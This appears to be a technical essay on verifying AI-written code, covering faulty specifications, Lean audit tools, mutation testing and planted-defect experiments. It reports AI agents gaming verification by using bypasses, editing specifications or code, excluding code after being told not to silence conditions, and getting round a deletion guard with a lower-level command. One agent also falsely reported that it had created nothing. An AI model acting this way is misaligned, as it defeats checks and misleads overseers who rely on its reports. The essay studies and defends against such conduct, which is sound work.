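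| Certificate authority | 17.3 | 2,696 | parsing of certificates and web requests | code that handles signatures |
| TLS 1.3 and chat client | 15.0 | 3,496 | nothing | everything |
| IKEv2, for private networks | 6.7 | 2,039 | nothing | everything |
| SSH, for remote login | 3.8 | 1,190 | nothing | everything |
| Hash map, written by a person | 1.8 | 5,039 | everything | – |

"The right result" here means agreement with a mathematical model. For X25519, a method for two computers to agree on a key, the model describes arithmetic modulo 2²⁵⁵ − 19, and GNATprove showed that the fast code computes the same values. The network protocols, which make up a third of the code, have no such model.

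The total number of conditions is a poor measure of how much the proofs establish. The hash map's contracts describe its full behaviour, and it has about nine times as many conditions per line as the SSH code. Reporting only that every condition in both modules was proved would hide this difference.

### Two defects that passed every proof

FrodoKEM is an encryption scheme with several parameter sets for different levels of security. One of its steps packs the bits of a message into a table of numbers. The agent's routine always packed two bits into each number, which is correct for the smallest parameter set, but the larger sets need three or four. Packing too few bits causes no overflow or out-of-bounds array read, so GNATprove reported no error. The code also passed the official test vectors (published inputs with their correct outputs) for the smallest set, and only the vectors for the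 larger sets exposed the defect.

The other defect was in SSH. After the two computers have agreed on a secret *K* and a hash *H* of their exchange, each derives several keys from them. A letter *X* distinguishes one key from another:

```
standard:  key = HASH(K ‖ H ‖ X ‖ session_id)
agent:     key = HASH(K ‖ X ‖ H ‖ session_id)
```

The agent had swapped two fields. The opening handshake still succeeded, because it depends on *H* and not on the derived keys. The mistake became apparent when the program exchanged its first encrypted packet with OpenSSH, the most widely used SSH software. A test between two copies of the agent's program would have passed, since both copies would have derived the same wrong keys.

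According to the project's own table, the proofs for FrodoKEM and SSH cover only run-time errors, so no specification described what the encoder or the key derivation should produce. Philipp describes the encoder defect as a correct proof of a wrong specification, but the specification of the encoder's output was missing rather than wrong. Specifying these outputs would have helped only if the agent had read the standard correctly. An agent that misreads the order of the fields can make the same mistake in the specification and in the code, and the proof will still succeed.

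### A sort that returns nothing

A specification can also look complete and omit half of what the user wants. Suppose a model turns the request for a sort function into this:

```
def WeakSpec (f : List Nat → List Nat) : Prop :=
  ∀ l, (f l).Pairwise (· ≤ ·)
```

It requires the output to be in order and nothing else. The following program satisfies it:

```
def badSort (_ : List Nat) : List Nat := []

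theorem badSort_ok : WeakSpec badSort :=
  fun _ => List.Pairwise.nil
```

Lean correctly accepts the proof, because an empty list has no two elements in the wrong order. The proof is one line long, whereas the proof for the real sort needed two lemmas and an induction.

The repair is less obvious than it seems. Several plausible extra conditions still allow a wrong result for the input [2, 1, 2]:

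| The output must be sorted and … | Wrong output it still allows |
|---|---|
| (nothing else) | [ ] |
| have the same length as the input | [0, 0, 0] |
| contain the same numbers, ignoring repeats | [1, 2] |
| have the same length and contain the same numbers | [1, 1, 2] |
| contain each number as often as the input does | none |

The last condition is that the output is a permutation of the input. Adding it to `WeakSpec`, as `(f l).Perm l`, gives `SortSpec`, which `isort` satisfies. Under `SortSpec`, [1, 2, 2] is the only possible answer, and `badSort` cannot be proved to meet it.

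Published collections have gaps like this too. In *A Benchmark for Vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) inspected a random sample of specifications that models had translated between Dafny, Verus and Lean. A handful had trivial solutions, some because the translation had lost conditions and others because the human author had never written them.

### Mistakes that make the proof easier

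Whether a proof attempt exposes a wrong specification depends on the direction of the mistake. A precondition limits the inputs for which the program has to work, and a postcondition limits the outputs it may return. If the precondition is too weak or the postcondition too strong, a correct program cannot meet the specification, so the proof fails and someone has a reason to check the specification. If the precondition is too strong or the postcondition too weak, the proof gets easier, so the mistake can go unnoticed. In the extreme case, *VerusEval* (2026) points out, every program passes if the precondition is never true or the postcondition is always true.

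*Spec-Harness* (2026) gives an example with both dangerous mistakes. The Java method `changeCase` should swap the case of a letter and return any other character unchanged. A model wrote a specification whose precondition excludes characters such as `+` and `~`, which the method should handle. The postcondition requires only that a lowercase letter become some uppercase letter, so a method that turned every lowercase letter into Q would pass. The verifier accepted the real method against this specification.

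The mistakes can be subtler than a missing clause. In a task from *Verus-SpecGym* (2026), a program has to pair up numbers that have no common divisor greater than 1. GPT-5.3-Codex wrote a specification that forbids only pairs of even numbers, so it accepts (3, 6). In another task, two models left out an assumption about the input. That omission is much less dangerous, because nobody could prove a program correct without the assumption.

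A wrong choice of type can have the same effect as an impossible precondition. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) describe a model that had to formalise a deliberately false step: if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51 (the right answer is 45). The model declared *x* to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the theorem's assumption never holds and the false conclusion becomes provable. Tolmach and Klaus work for a company that sells verification, but this example is easy to check by hand.

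### Theorems that hold in one direction only

Even a specification without mistakes may cover only half of the desired behaviour. The theorem about the LRAT checker in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* is in essence:

accepts(*F*, *c*) → *F* is unsatisfiable

Here *F* is a formula and *c* a certificate. Like con-leche's theorem, this one holds even for a checker that rejects everything, though users would notice that at once. It also holds for a checker that rejects valid certificates only when the file contains a particular pattern, which users might not notice. Philipp raises this possibility as a backdoor that the specification permits. Apart from the benchmarks, only 14 worked examples in the specification constrain what the checker must accept.

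Such a backdoor cannot make anyone believe a false result, but it can do harm in other settings. For example, a browser's certificate checker that is proved never to accept a forged certificate could still reject one company's genuine certificate and make its website unreachable.

A completeness theorem would rule this out:

*c* is a valid certificate for *F* → accepts(*F*, *c*)

A hidden trigger would make this statement false, so no proof of it could exist. However, somebody has to define "valid" without reference to the checker, which gives people another definition to review. The theorem also has to exclude inputs that exceed the available memory. Lean's kernel cannot be fully complete, because its equality test does not always finish.

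Both theorems cover only the answer that a function returns. A checker that also copied its input to a hidden output channel would satisfy them, and so would one that computed the right answer but printed the wrong one. An early version of Philipp's fast checker still passed verification after somebody swapped its exit calls, and it then printed "verified" for every certificate it rejected. The agents closed the printing gap by adding a precondition to the function that prints "verified", which requires the program to have established the claim before the call. The body of that function, which does the printing, remains trusted.

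Timing needs a different kind of property altogether. `SortSpec` judges one run at a time. To say that a program does not leak a secret through its running time, one has to compare two runs:

for all public inputs *p* and secrets *s₁*, *s₂*: trace(*p*, *s₁*) = trace(*p*, *s₂*)

The trace lists the branches the program takes and the memory addresses it uses. If it is the same for every secret, an observer who sees only the trace learns nothing about the secret. A processor can still leak the secret through effects the trace leaves out, such as instructions whose duration depends on the values they operate on. Philipp did not prove that the trace is the same for every secret and relied on two testing tools, TIMECOP and dudect.

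### How much a reviewer has to read

Someone has to compare the formal statement with its intended meaning, and the statement is often much longer than it looks. Kevin Buzzard, who runs the Xena blog, gives a two-line Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem that compiles but is false. The statement is that *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* ≠ *cⁿ* for all natural numbers when *n* ≥ 3, but Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Any Lean expert would spot this, and the missing proof would reveal the error anyway.

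The classification of finite simple groups, which lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry, is far harder to check. The company Axiom recently announced a formal proof of it. The file that states the theorem imports over 250,000 lines from Tau Ceti, an AI-written library. About 5,600 of those lines contain the relevant definitions, including those of the 26 "sporadic" groups that fit no general pattern. Buzzard has not met anyone who claims to have checked these definitions carefully.

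According to Buzzard, the strongest evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system could prove it. This is good evidence that no definition of a sporadic group describes some other group by mistake. If one did, the real group would probably be missing from the list, and the theorem that the list is complete would be false. The proof is much weaker evidence against a definition that is too broad, because extra entries leave the list complete and make the theorem easier to prove.

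Sometimes the formal statement is a different theorem from the paper's main result. Buzzard counts 290 theorems with Lean code in OpenAI's October release. In about 38 of them (13%), the code does not state the paper's main result, and OpenAI never said that it did. One paper sets out to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra from 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary from that paper, so the code does not prove the conjecture.

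Software can at least work out which definitions matter. OathTech's *lean-tcb* computes a theorem's dependency closure, meaning all the definitions that its statement uses, directly or through other definitions. It starts with the theorem and follows references according to the kind of declaration:

| Declaration | What the tool follows |
|---|---|
| theorem | the statement, but not the proof |
| definition | the type and the body |
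| inductive type | the type and its constructors |
| axiom | the statement |

The tool skips proofs because the kernel checks them, but it follows the bodies of definitions because they determine what a name means. For a theorem that 2 is prime, it lists the theorem and the definitions of "prime" and "divides" for review. It does not list a lemma that only the proof uses.

For verified programs, these rules include more than a reviewer needs to read. The statement `SortSpec isort` mentions `isort`, so the closure contains the definitions of `isort` and `ins` as well as `SortSpec`. But the theorem guarantees that `isort` sorts, however it is implemented, so the reviewer can skip `isort` and `ins`. In a project with 100,000 lines of verified code, the review is feasible only if the reviewer can skip such definitions.

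The lean-tcb tool can also make the list look too short. By default, it collapses everything from libraries, which is reasonable for Mathlib, since experts have checked it, but not for a library that nobody has read. Lean also sometimes inserts the meaning of a symbol such as ≤ directly into a statement. The tool then follows the inserted code but may not list the name of its definition. The developers call lean-tcb experimental and say they wrote it mainly with AI and that nobody has audited it independently.

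### How good model-written specifications are

Published measurements of how well models write specifications range from nearly perfect to very poor. In CLEVER, a benchmark of 161 short programming problems, a model must write a Lean specification from an English description, then prove it equivalent to a hidden reference written by a person. In the original evaluation, models did this for at most 3 problems, and they completed the whole task, including a verified program, for only 1.

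Sosso, Arora and Spitters repeated the evaluation with newer agents in *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (2026). Claude Opus 4.6 proved equivalence for 67 problems and completed the whole task for 59. The researchers examined the failures and found that 80 of the 161 reference specifications were arguably wrong. CLEVER's developers reviewed and accepted all of these findings. For 13 more problems, the description allowed a reasonable reading that differed from the reference. The agents judged that Claude had written a valid specification for 159 problems, and the researchers inspected those judgments.

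More than half of the faulty references came from pitfalls in writing Lean. The commonest, in 15 problems, was to write "and" where the author meant "if … then":

```
∀ i, i < n ∧ good i      -- written
∀ i, i < n → good i      -- meant
```

The upper line requires every natural number to be smaller than `n`, so no program can satisfy it. Other faults made the reference too weak, and those are harder to notice. Of the 81 problems with a flawed reference or helper definition, Claude reported a fault in the reference for only 44 when it tried to prove programs correct against the references. For 34, it proved a program correct against the flawed version, so a successful proof is poor evidence that the specification is right.

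*VeriBench* (Miranda, Daruru and colleagues, 2026) reports far lower scores. Its agents receive a Python program and must produce a Lean version with theorems and proofs. Every file from Codex and Claude Code passed Lean's type checker, but on a scale from 0 to 1 the theorems scored only about 0.10 for equivalence with those human curators had chosen. No system scored above 0.156.

Both studies tested Codex with the model GPT-5.4, so the model itself cannot explain the difference:

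| | CLEVER, "valid" | CLEVER, "accepted" | VeriBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent receives | an English description | an English description | a Python program with its description and tests |
| Its specification has to match | any reasonable reading | one reference | a set of theorems that a curator chose |
| Who or what decides | the agent | Lean, by checking a proof | another language model |
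| Result for GPT-5.4 | 93% of problems | 37% of problems | average rating of 0.10 |

The VeriBench figure is an average rating, not a success rate, so it does not mean that a tenth of the specifications were right. An agent that proves useful theorems other than the curator's gets a low rating. The ratings are also uncertain, because Miranda and colleagues did not calibrate the judge that produced them. When they compared a similar model-based judge with human ratings, they found a correlation of 0.61 but a rank correlation of only 0.38. Only about 57% of the reference theorems have complete proofs, so some of the others may be false.

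CLEVER's 93% is probably too high as an estimate of how often a user would get the right specification, because the agents graded their own work on short, well-described functions. Its 37% is too low, because half of the references were faulty. Checking equivalence with a reference can also overstate success, because two self-contradictory specifications count as equivalent when no program satisfies either. Sosso and colleagues found two such cases.

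Tests can also miss errors in a specification. *Beyond Type-checking* (Nair, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example whose postcondition accepted every correct output in the tests and rejected every wrong one. Despite this perfect score, the specification was useless because its precondition accepted none of the required inputs. The paper does not measure how often models make this mistake.

A model that sees faulty code can also copy its mistakes into the specification. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) gave models a description together with a faulty C program. The specification agreed with the description for only about a quarter of the faulty programs. When the verifier accepted a faulty program, the model had more often copied the program's mistake than written a specification that was too weak. This is a good reason to have the specification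 written before the code, or by an agent that cannot see the code.

### Ways to catch a wrong specification

Human review is the only remedy that compares the specification directly with what people want, but it is fallible. People wrote the CLEVER references for a benchmark that was meant to be correct, and half of them had faults. Review also gets harder as the volume grows. FrodoKEM took about six hours of supervision, compared with about six weeks for a junior developer's version, so specifications now arrive much faster. Handing the review to models helps only partly. Tolmach and Klaus cite a study in which models judging Verus specifications missed a quarter of the faults.

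Test vectors come from the standard's publishers, so an agent's misreading of the standard does not affect them, though it can affect tests that the agent writes itself. Test vectors cover only the cases that somebody chose, and for FrodoKEM the vectors for one parameter set were not enough.

Interoperability tests run the program against software that other people wrote from the same standard. Philipp used OpenSSL, OpenSSH and strongSwan, among others. These tests suit protocols well, because a mistake such as the swapped fields is invisible until a different implementation reads the output. However, they need an existing counterpart, and one that follows the standard rarely sends the malformed messages an attacker would. The tests also pass if both programs implement the same misreading of the standard.

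People can also test a specification by running it. Checking whether `WeakSpec` accepts the output [ ] for the input [2, 1] would have exposed the error. In *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, Isabelle computed the specification's results for 958 small logic programs, and all of them matched the results from the solver clingo. This only works for specifications that a computer can evaluate, so a statement about all possible programs or infinitely many inputs has to be restricted to small cases first.

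Philipp would like standards bodies to publish formal specifications alongside their prose. If SSH had such a specification, the swapped fields would have produced a condition that nobody could prove. But published standards also contain mistakes. The agents found a misplaced parenthesis in the SMT-LIB standard's definition of one remainder operation.

### Specifications with exactly one answer

Henniger, Chong and Amin (2026), in *Djinnlang*, take a different approach and have a tool reject specifications that leave anything open. In their language, people write only specifications, and a model supplies the program and the proofs in Dafny. Let *pre* be a function's precondition and *q*(*x*, *o*) its specification, which relates an input *x* to an output *o*. Besides proving the program correct, the model has to prove two statements about the specification itself:

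- Unambiguity: for all *x*, *o₁*, *o₂*, if *pre*(*x*), *q*(*x*, *o₁*) and *q*(*x*, *o₂*), then *o₁* = *o₂*.
- Existence: for all *x*, if *pre*(*x*), then some *o* satisfies *q*(*x*, *o*).

`WeakSpec` fails the unambiguity test because it allows both [ ] and [1, 2] as outputs for the input [2, 1]. The faulty CLEVER references that no program can satisfy would fail the existence test. Djinnlang's translator is written in Djinnlang and has a 4,088-line specification. While drafting that specification, Henniger and colleagues found four mistakes because the model could not prove one of the required statements.

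An impossible precondition makes both statements true, because neither applies to any input. Djinnlang also requires every caller to prove the precondition, so the rest of the program could never call a function with an impossible one.

A specification can allow exactly one output for every input and still be wrong. "Pack two bits into each number" and the key derivation with its fields swapped are both unambiguous but incorrect. The rule requiring a single output might still have helped in Philipp's project, because it would have rejected FrodoKEM and SSH modules that had no functional specification. Somebody would have had to write down what each module should compute, and a reviewer could then have compared one line with the standard.

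The requirement can be a burden when several answers are equally good. The specification for a function that sorts people by age has to define the order of two people of the same age, even if nobody cares which comes first. Djinnlang does not support concurrent programs, and its specifications do not cover running time. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each produced a verified solver from the same Sudoku specification. After a round of optimisation, one solver took 0.13 seconds on a set of hard puzzles and the other took 47.8 seconds.

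The table compares these checks on the three faulty examples:

| Check | FrodoKEM encoder | SSH key derivation | `WeakSpec` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test vectors | caught it, with the larger sets | would catch it, if they include derived keys | would catch `badSort` |
| Interoperability test | would catch it with the larger sets | caught it | no counterpart to test against |
| Running the specification | nothing to run | nothing to run | would catch it |
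| Existence proof | no | no | no |
| Unambiguity proof | would reveal that a specification is missing | would reveal that a specification is missing | would catch it |

### Whether only the specification is left to trust

Henniger and colleagues call the specification "the only trusted, human-generated artifact". Read narrowly, this means that a programmer contributes nothing else that needs trust, which fairly describes the design. In the evaluation, however, models wrote the three test specifications and the researchers checked them.

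The claim is wrong as a description of the trusted computing base, and it conflicts with the paper's own list of limitations. Users also have to trust the translator, the fixed code that runs each program's steps, the input and output routines, Dafny, Boogie, Z3, the compiler, the runtime and the hardware. The Sudoku specification has 70 lines, while Z3 alone has over 500,000. Philipp's experience with Verus shows that these parts matter, because three faults in its front end each allow a false statement to pass, however carefully someone has read the specification.

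The claim is more convincing as advice about where to look first. None of the defects Philipp describes in the SPARK project came from GNATprove, its solvers or GCC, even though the test vectors and interoperability tests ran the compiled programs and could have exposed a compiler fault. In CLEVER, half the specifications were faulty, whereas most known solver and kernel bugs appear only on unusual inputs. That comparison applies to honest mistakes, but not to an agent looking for any way to pass the check.

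## Audit procedures tested with planted defects

An audit repeats the checks on a verified program under conditions that its author could not influence. This matters most when the author is an AI agent, because the same agent may write the code, run the verifier and report the result. A full audit has six steps:

1. Fix the specification. A person reviews it and stores it where the agent cannot change it.
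2. Rebuild the program and its proofs from the source files in an isolated environment, ignoring any compiled files the agent supplied.
3. Compare the statement the agent proved with the reviewed one, including every definition it uses.
4. List all axioms and verification bypasses, the language features that make a verifier accept a fact without proof.
5. Recheck the proofs with independent checkers.
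6. Compare the findings with the trust manifest, and treat anything unlisted as a failure.

The auditor has to freeze the specification before building the Lean file, because the build can run code that the agent wrote, and that code may change the specification.

### Lean's levels of validation

The Lean Language Reference describes four levels of checking, each stricter than the one before:

| Check | What it adds | What it still assumes |
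|---|---|---|
| Check marks in the editor, or a successful build | finds gaps in this theorem's own proof and honest bugs in tactics | honest libraries, with no unfinished proofs or false axioms |
| `#print axioms` | finds unfinished proofs and added axioms in everything the theorem depends on | honest libraries |
| `lean4checker` | finds theorems that entered Lean's records without passing the kernel | well-formed compiled files, and a build that did not compromise the machine |
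| comparator | finds changed statements, and contains malicious code during the build | a correct reference statement, a secure sandbox, and no bug common to all the checkers used |

The first three levels suit honest work, where the main risk is a mistake. They cover parts of steps 4 and 5, but none of them compares the theorem with a trusted copy.

For the second level, the output should contain no axioms beyond Lean's three standard ones. Since version 4.29.0, every result that Lean obtains by native evaluation appears as a separate axiom with `_native` in its name. Proofs that use native evaluation, such as those for SymCrypt, would therefore fail an audit that permits only the standard axioms.

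To use comparator, the auditor first writes a "challenge", a trusted file with blanks for the agent to fill in. For the sort function it could contain `SortSpec` and these two lines:

```
def isort : List Nat → List Nat := sorry
theorem isort_correct : SortSpec isort := sorry
```

The agent submits a "solution" file with a program and a proof in place of each `sorry`. A configuration file names the theorem, the blank definition and the permitted axioms. According to Reservoir's *Comparator*, the tool then works as follows:

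1. It builds both files in a sandbox and exports the results.
2. It confirms that every definition used in the challenge's statement is the same in the solution, apart from the blanks.
3. It rejects the solution if the proof uses an axiom that is not on the list.
4. It sends the exported solution through Lean's kernel and any other checkers the auditor has chosen.

The second step would catch an agent that redefined ≤ so that it held between any two numbers. But for a blank definition, comparator checks little more than the name, the type and the axioms. That is enough for `isort`, because `SortSpec` allows only one output for each input, but not for a challenge to give a statement equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis, where the expected answer is "true" or "false". A solver could fill the blank with the Riemann hypothesis itself, and the proof would be trivial. So somebody has to review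 what the solver put in each blank.

Comparator's guarantee does not cover the compiled program, where an override could still replace `isort`. SafeVerify, another tool for comparing Lean proofs with reference statements, has the same limit. SafeVerify's description on Reservoir, Lean's package registry, suggests searching the source code separately for override annotations.

The Lean Language Reference's *Lake* lists seven requirements for a trustworthy result. The auditor must trust everything the challenge imports, and also the build configuration and its dependencies. The build must start without compiled files from an earlier run, under an ordinary user account, and in a sandbox that is available only on Linux. The checkers must not share a soundness bug that lets a false proof through, and the solution must not exploit an unknown flaw elsewhere on the machine. During the build, the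 sandbox hides the user's home directory, blocks the network and allows changes only to the project's build directory.

Lean users have disagreed about how much the clean start matters. In December 2025 Rute argued that it guards against attacks too sophisticated for AI at the time. Another user suggested deleting the build directory instead. This removes old compiled files but does not undo changes that an earlier build outside the sandbox made to the challenge. Using a fresh copy of the challenge on a fresh virtual machine avoids both problems and takes little extra work. Rute's judgment about AI is also out of date, since models found and exploited several kernel bugs the following summer.

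The procedure has become easier to run. In June 2026 comparator was still a separate tool, and The Lean Language Reference listed only two supported kernels. Comparator is now part of Lean's build tool as `lake comparator`, with the same `--paranoid` option as `lake check`. The command returns separate codes for an accepted solution, a rejected solution, and a check that could not run. An automated audit has to treat the third code as a failure, because otherwise a missing program could be mistaken for a pass.

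### Why audits look for bypasses

Verifiers provide bypasses for good reasons, such as describing hardware or libraries outside the verified code. *TLA-Verus* (2026) points out that the same features can make a proof empty, because the proof can assume what it should establish and the verifier will still report success.

An agent in the SPARK project silenced conditions it could not prove, so Philipp added a rule against this to its instructions. The agent stopped, but excluded code from verification in many places instead. An automatic ban on exclusions would have been wrong, because some code, such as the part that opens network connections, has to be excluded. The project therefore relied on written instructions and human review.

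*AlphaVerus* (2024) describes a system in which a language model translates Dafny programs into Verus and receives its accepted translations as examples for the next round. The researchers tested it on 100 programs without its filtering stage. At first the model used a bypass in only one program, but that program became an example, and soon the model was using the bypass everywhere. When the researchers blocked it, the model found other bypasses, including trivial specifications. The system kept showing the model bypasses as examples of success, so this could happen without any intention to deceive.

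In *AutoVerus* (2024), language models, mainly GPT-4o, produced 2,637 candidate proofs for Rust programs, and a filter rejected 326 of them (12.4%) as unsafe. The filter compares the executable code and the specification with the originals and searches for bypasses. The paper does not break down the 326 rejections, so some may have been accidental edits. The rate shows why a filter is necessary, but it is weak evidence of how often current models cheat.

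Changing the task is at least as important a form of cheating as using bypasses. *Reducing the Costs of Proof Synthesis on Rust Systems* (2026) reports that models most often cheated by modifying the specification, and that smaller models were especially prone to it. Its filter fingerprints each function's specification before and after the model's work and rejects any difference. *DafnyPro* (2026) describes a similar comparison for the program itself, because models sometimes altered the code they were supposed to prove correct. Bursuc and colleagues also check submissions for known patterns of cheating before running the proof checker, and count a task as solved only if both checks pass.

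A filter that rejects every bypass would also reject programs that legitimately need one. The filter in *TLA-Verus* rejects only bypasses that were not already in the task. The system in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* lists each permitted bypass in its trust manifest, with a reason, and a scanner fails the build if the code and the manifest differ. A manifest would also have suited the SPARK project, because it could have permitted the network code and still flagged any other exclusion.

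Even without bypasses, a successful verification run may prove very little. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) used Claude Opus 4.7 to reproduce an earlier system that generates code through Dafny. Dafny accepted 99.1% of the samples for HumanEval's 164 short programming problems. Of those, 94.7% had no postcondition at all, and only 1.9% had one that referred to a definition in a separate specification. The earlier system was not designed to produce such specifications, so the result is mainly a criticism of the acceptance rate as a measure.

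Vempaty and colleagues recommend a quick automatic test for such references. The test can reject a good postcondition that doesn't need a separate definition, and it passes a definition that is always true. Step 3 of the audit is stricter because it requires the agent to prove a specific statement that someone has reviewed.

### Mutation testing

Filters and comparisons are programs too, and they can fail silently. In the zero-trust project, an agent found that one of its own checks had compared no files because the file names were wrong. A good way to find such failures is to plant a defect that the check should reject.

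Mutation testing does this automatically. A tool makes a small change to verified code, such as replacing one comparison with another, and runs the verifier again. If the verifier accepts the changed program, called a mutant, then either the change is harmless or the specification does not rule it out. Three mutants of the function `ins` from the insertion sort illustrate this. `WeakSpec` is the faulty specification that requires only a sorted output:

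| Change | Effect on `isort` | Can it meet `SortSpec`? | Can it meet `WeakSpec`? |
|---|---|---|---|
| `a ≤ b` becomes `b ≤ a` | sorts in descending order | no | no |
| the last branch drops `b` | loses elements | no | yes |
| `a ≤ b` becomes `a < b` | none | yes | yes |

The second mutant reveals the gap in `WeakSpec`. The third meets every specification that `isort` meets, so even a perfect specification would not reject every mutant.

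The zero-trust project created 500 mutants of its three fast checkers and 14 example programs. Eight did not compile, and Verus rejected 396 of the other 492 (80.5%). An agent then read the code of the 96 survivors and sorted them by cause:

| Why the mutant survived | Number |
|---|---|
| The checker only rejects more certificates than before | 32 |
| The change affects code that reads certificates, whose output a verified checker examines later | 25 |
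| An example function has no postcondition, or one that the mutant still satisfies | 19 |
| The program behaves as before | 10 |
| The change affects how the program reports its verdict | 5 |
| The specification leaves part of an object's initial state open | 5 |

Most of the planted defects that survived verification do not threaten the guarantee. The largest group survives because the checkers' theorems cover soundness but not completeness. The rejection rate is therefore not the probability that verification would catch a real bug. The classification of survivors depends heavily on the agent's reading, since the project tested only 48 of them.

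Mutation testing provides little evidence about the verifier itself. No surviving mutant pointed to a fault in how Verus generates its verification conditions, but the surviving mutants also didn't reveal the three known soundness bugs in its front end.

The method also works for code that has tests instead of proofs. A reviewer made 18 targeted changes to the trusted parser for bit-vector and floating-point queries, and 15 of them passed the agents' original tests. Three of the 15 could have made the system certify a false result, for example by confusing "greater than" with "greater than or equal to". The agents added 101 tests, which now catch all 18. This is a much better reason than the original tests were to trust a parser that no human has read and that has no second implementation.

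The most serious problem was that a verified checker could still print the wrong verdict, as the five surviving mutants that affected the verdict showed. Verus accepted all six further mutants written to alter the printed verdict. After the agents added the precondition on printing "verified", Verus rejected all 23 mutants of the code that reports the checkers' verdicts, including those six.

### Sixty-one planted defects

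Mutation testing makes small mechanical changes. To imitate an agent that wants a passing verdict for a false claim, the project also planted 61 defects on purpose and ran them through its automatic checks:

| Class of defect | Planted | Passed at first | Passed after fixes | What stops it now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False certificate for a satisfiable formula | 5 | 0 | – | verified checker |
| Mismatch between Verus's intermediate code and the solver query | 39 | 0 | – | translation validator |
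| Change to a protected specification | 3 | 2 | 0 | file protection |
| Hidden verification bypass | 4 | 2 | 0 | bypass scanner |
| Test that cannot fail | 7 | 7 | 0 | check for empty tests |
| False verdict from trusted output code | 3 | 3 | 0 | bypass scanner, using the manifest |
| Total | 61 | 14 | 0 | |

Of the 61 planted defects, 14 got through. The verified checker and the translation validator stopped all 44 defects aimed at them, but the ordinary programs that protect files, search for bypasses and run tests let through 14 of 17 (82%).

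Some of these programs recognised particular commands or file types instead of the thing they were meant to guard. Other cases had no guard at all, such as tests that could not fail. One gap did not appear in the table. The translation validator worked, but no automatic rule required its use, and agents had been running it only because they were instructed to. The agent coordinating the project found this by searching for every place that called the validator. The project now accepts a change to a checker only if a validation report for that exact version shows complete success.

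The false verdicts matter most, because they show a limit of the earlier repair. One planted change was inside the trusted function that prints the result, so Verus still accepted the program. The changed program could print "verified" for a certificate that the checker had rejected. The exit code still indicated failure, so the defect would have misled a person reading the screen but not a script that checked the exit code. Since no proof covers this function, the manifest now stores a fingerprint of every file of trusted output code, and the scanner rejects any change to those files.

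That defect came from an abandoned version of the experiment. Philipp had first instructed AI agents to find their own ways to deceive the project's checks, but the models' safety guardrails blocked or stopped the work. Before stopping, one agent had saved the change to the printing function, yet it wrote in its final report that it had created nothing. An auditor should therefore inspect the files directly, regardless of what the agent reports.

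The zeros in the table need careful reading because 36 of the 39 mismatches came from the validator's own test suite, so the validator's developers had already had the chance to make it reject them. Another was a false proof that an earlier review had found and the agents had fixed. The five false certificates are also a small sample, but the checker's theorem covers every possible certificate, and the tests mainly confirm that the running program behaves as the theorem requires.

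No theorem extends the process tools' results beyond the listed attacks. The agent coordinating the project wrote most of the list, so it contains only attacks that this agent could name. The "after" figures come from rerunning the list that the fixes were written for. Even if the 17 relevant defects had been new and drawn at random, the tools could have stopped them all and still have a true rate of letting defects through of about 16%, since at that rate they would stop all 17 about one time in twenty.

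After the first fix for the false verdicts, a reviewer from outside the project devised two new variants of the attack. Both passed, which is a discouraging result, though the test was small. The project then extended the protection to whole files, which stopped them. In a better test, outsiders would write a new set of defects after the developers had finished their fixes, and report how many passed on the first attempt.

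### Putting the guards out of the agents' reach

All the guards ran under the same user account as the agents, so an agent that found an unguarded way to write files could change a protected file and then the stored fingerprint that was supposed to reveal the change. The coordinating agent attempted a similar bypass while cleaning up after the experiment. When a guard blocked it from deleting a leftover branch of the code, it tried a lower-level command that the guard did not cover, and only a separate permission system stopped it. The agent was doing a legitimate task, so an audit cannot rely on an agent's good intentions to stop it from bypassing guards.

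*Zero-Trust Formal Methods* leaves the remedy to future work and mentions sandboxing by the operating system and signatures made outside the agents' environment. A signed build attestation is a statement of how somebody produced a file, together with the file's fingerprint and a digital signature. A separately controlled build machine runs the audit where the agents have no account. The two remedies address different problems:

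| Problem | Signed attestation | Separately controlled build machine |
|---|---|---|
| Someone replaces the program after the audit | reveals it, if users check the signature | does not help once the file has left the machine |
| An agent edits the guards or the manifest | does not help if the agent controls the build or the key | prevents it, if the agent cannot reach the machine |
| A guard has a blind spot | does not help | does not help |
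| The specification is wrong | does not help | does not help |

The separate machine should come first. A signature shows who vouched for a file, but a service that signs whatever the agents' account sends it would also sign tampered results. Once the audit runs on a machine the agents cannot change, that machine's signature lets users confirm that they received the program it audited. The machine still has to build untrusted code, so it needs a sandbox and a clean state for each audit.

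Several machines can also be used to check one another's builds if the builds are reproducible, meaning that the same source always produces the same bytes. The zero-trust project already has a separate agent rebuild each program and compare the result bit by bit with the original, but on the same machine. Lean has become better suited to such comparisons because, according to the Lean Language Reference, identical compiled modules produce identical archives on any machine since version 4.33.0.

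An auditor who only wants to check the proof can place less trust in the build machine. According to the Lean manual, a third party may build the export of a very large proof, which the auditor then examines with their own checkers. If the third party tampers with the proof, the checkers should reject it. But `lake comparator` checks such an export without connecting it to the project's source code. An auditor who wants to run the program still has to establish that the executable came from the same source as the proof.
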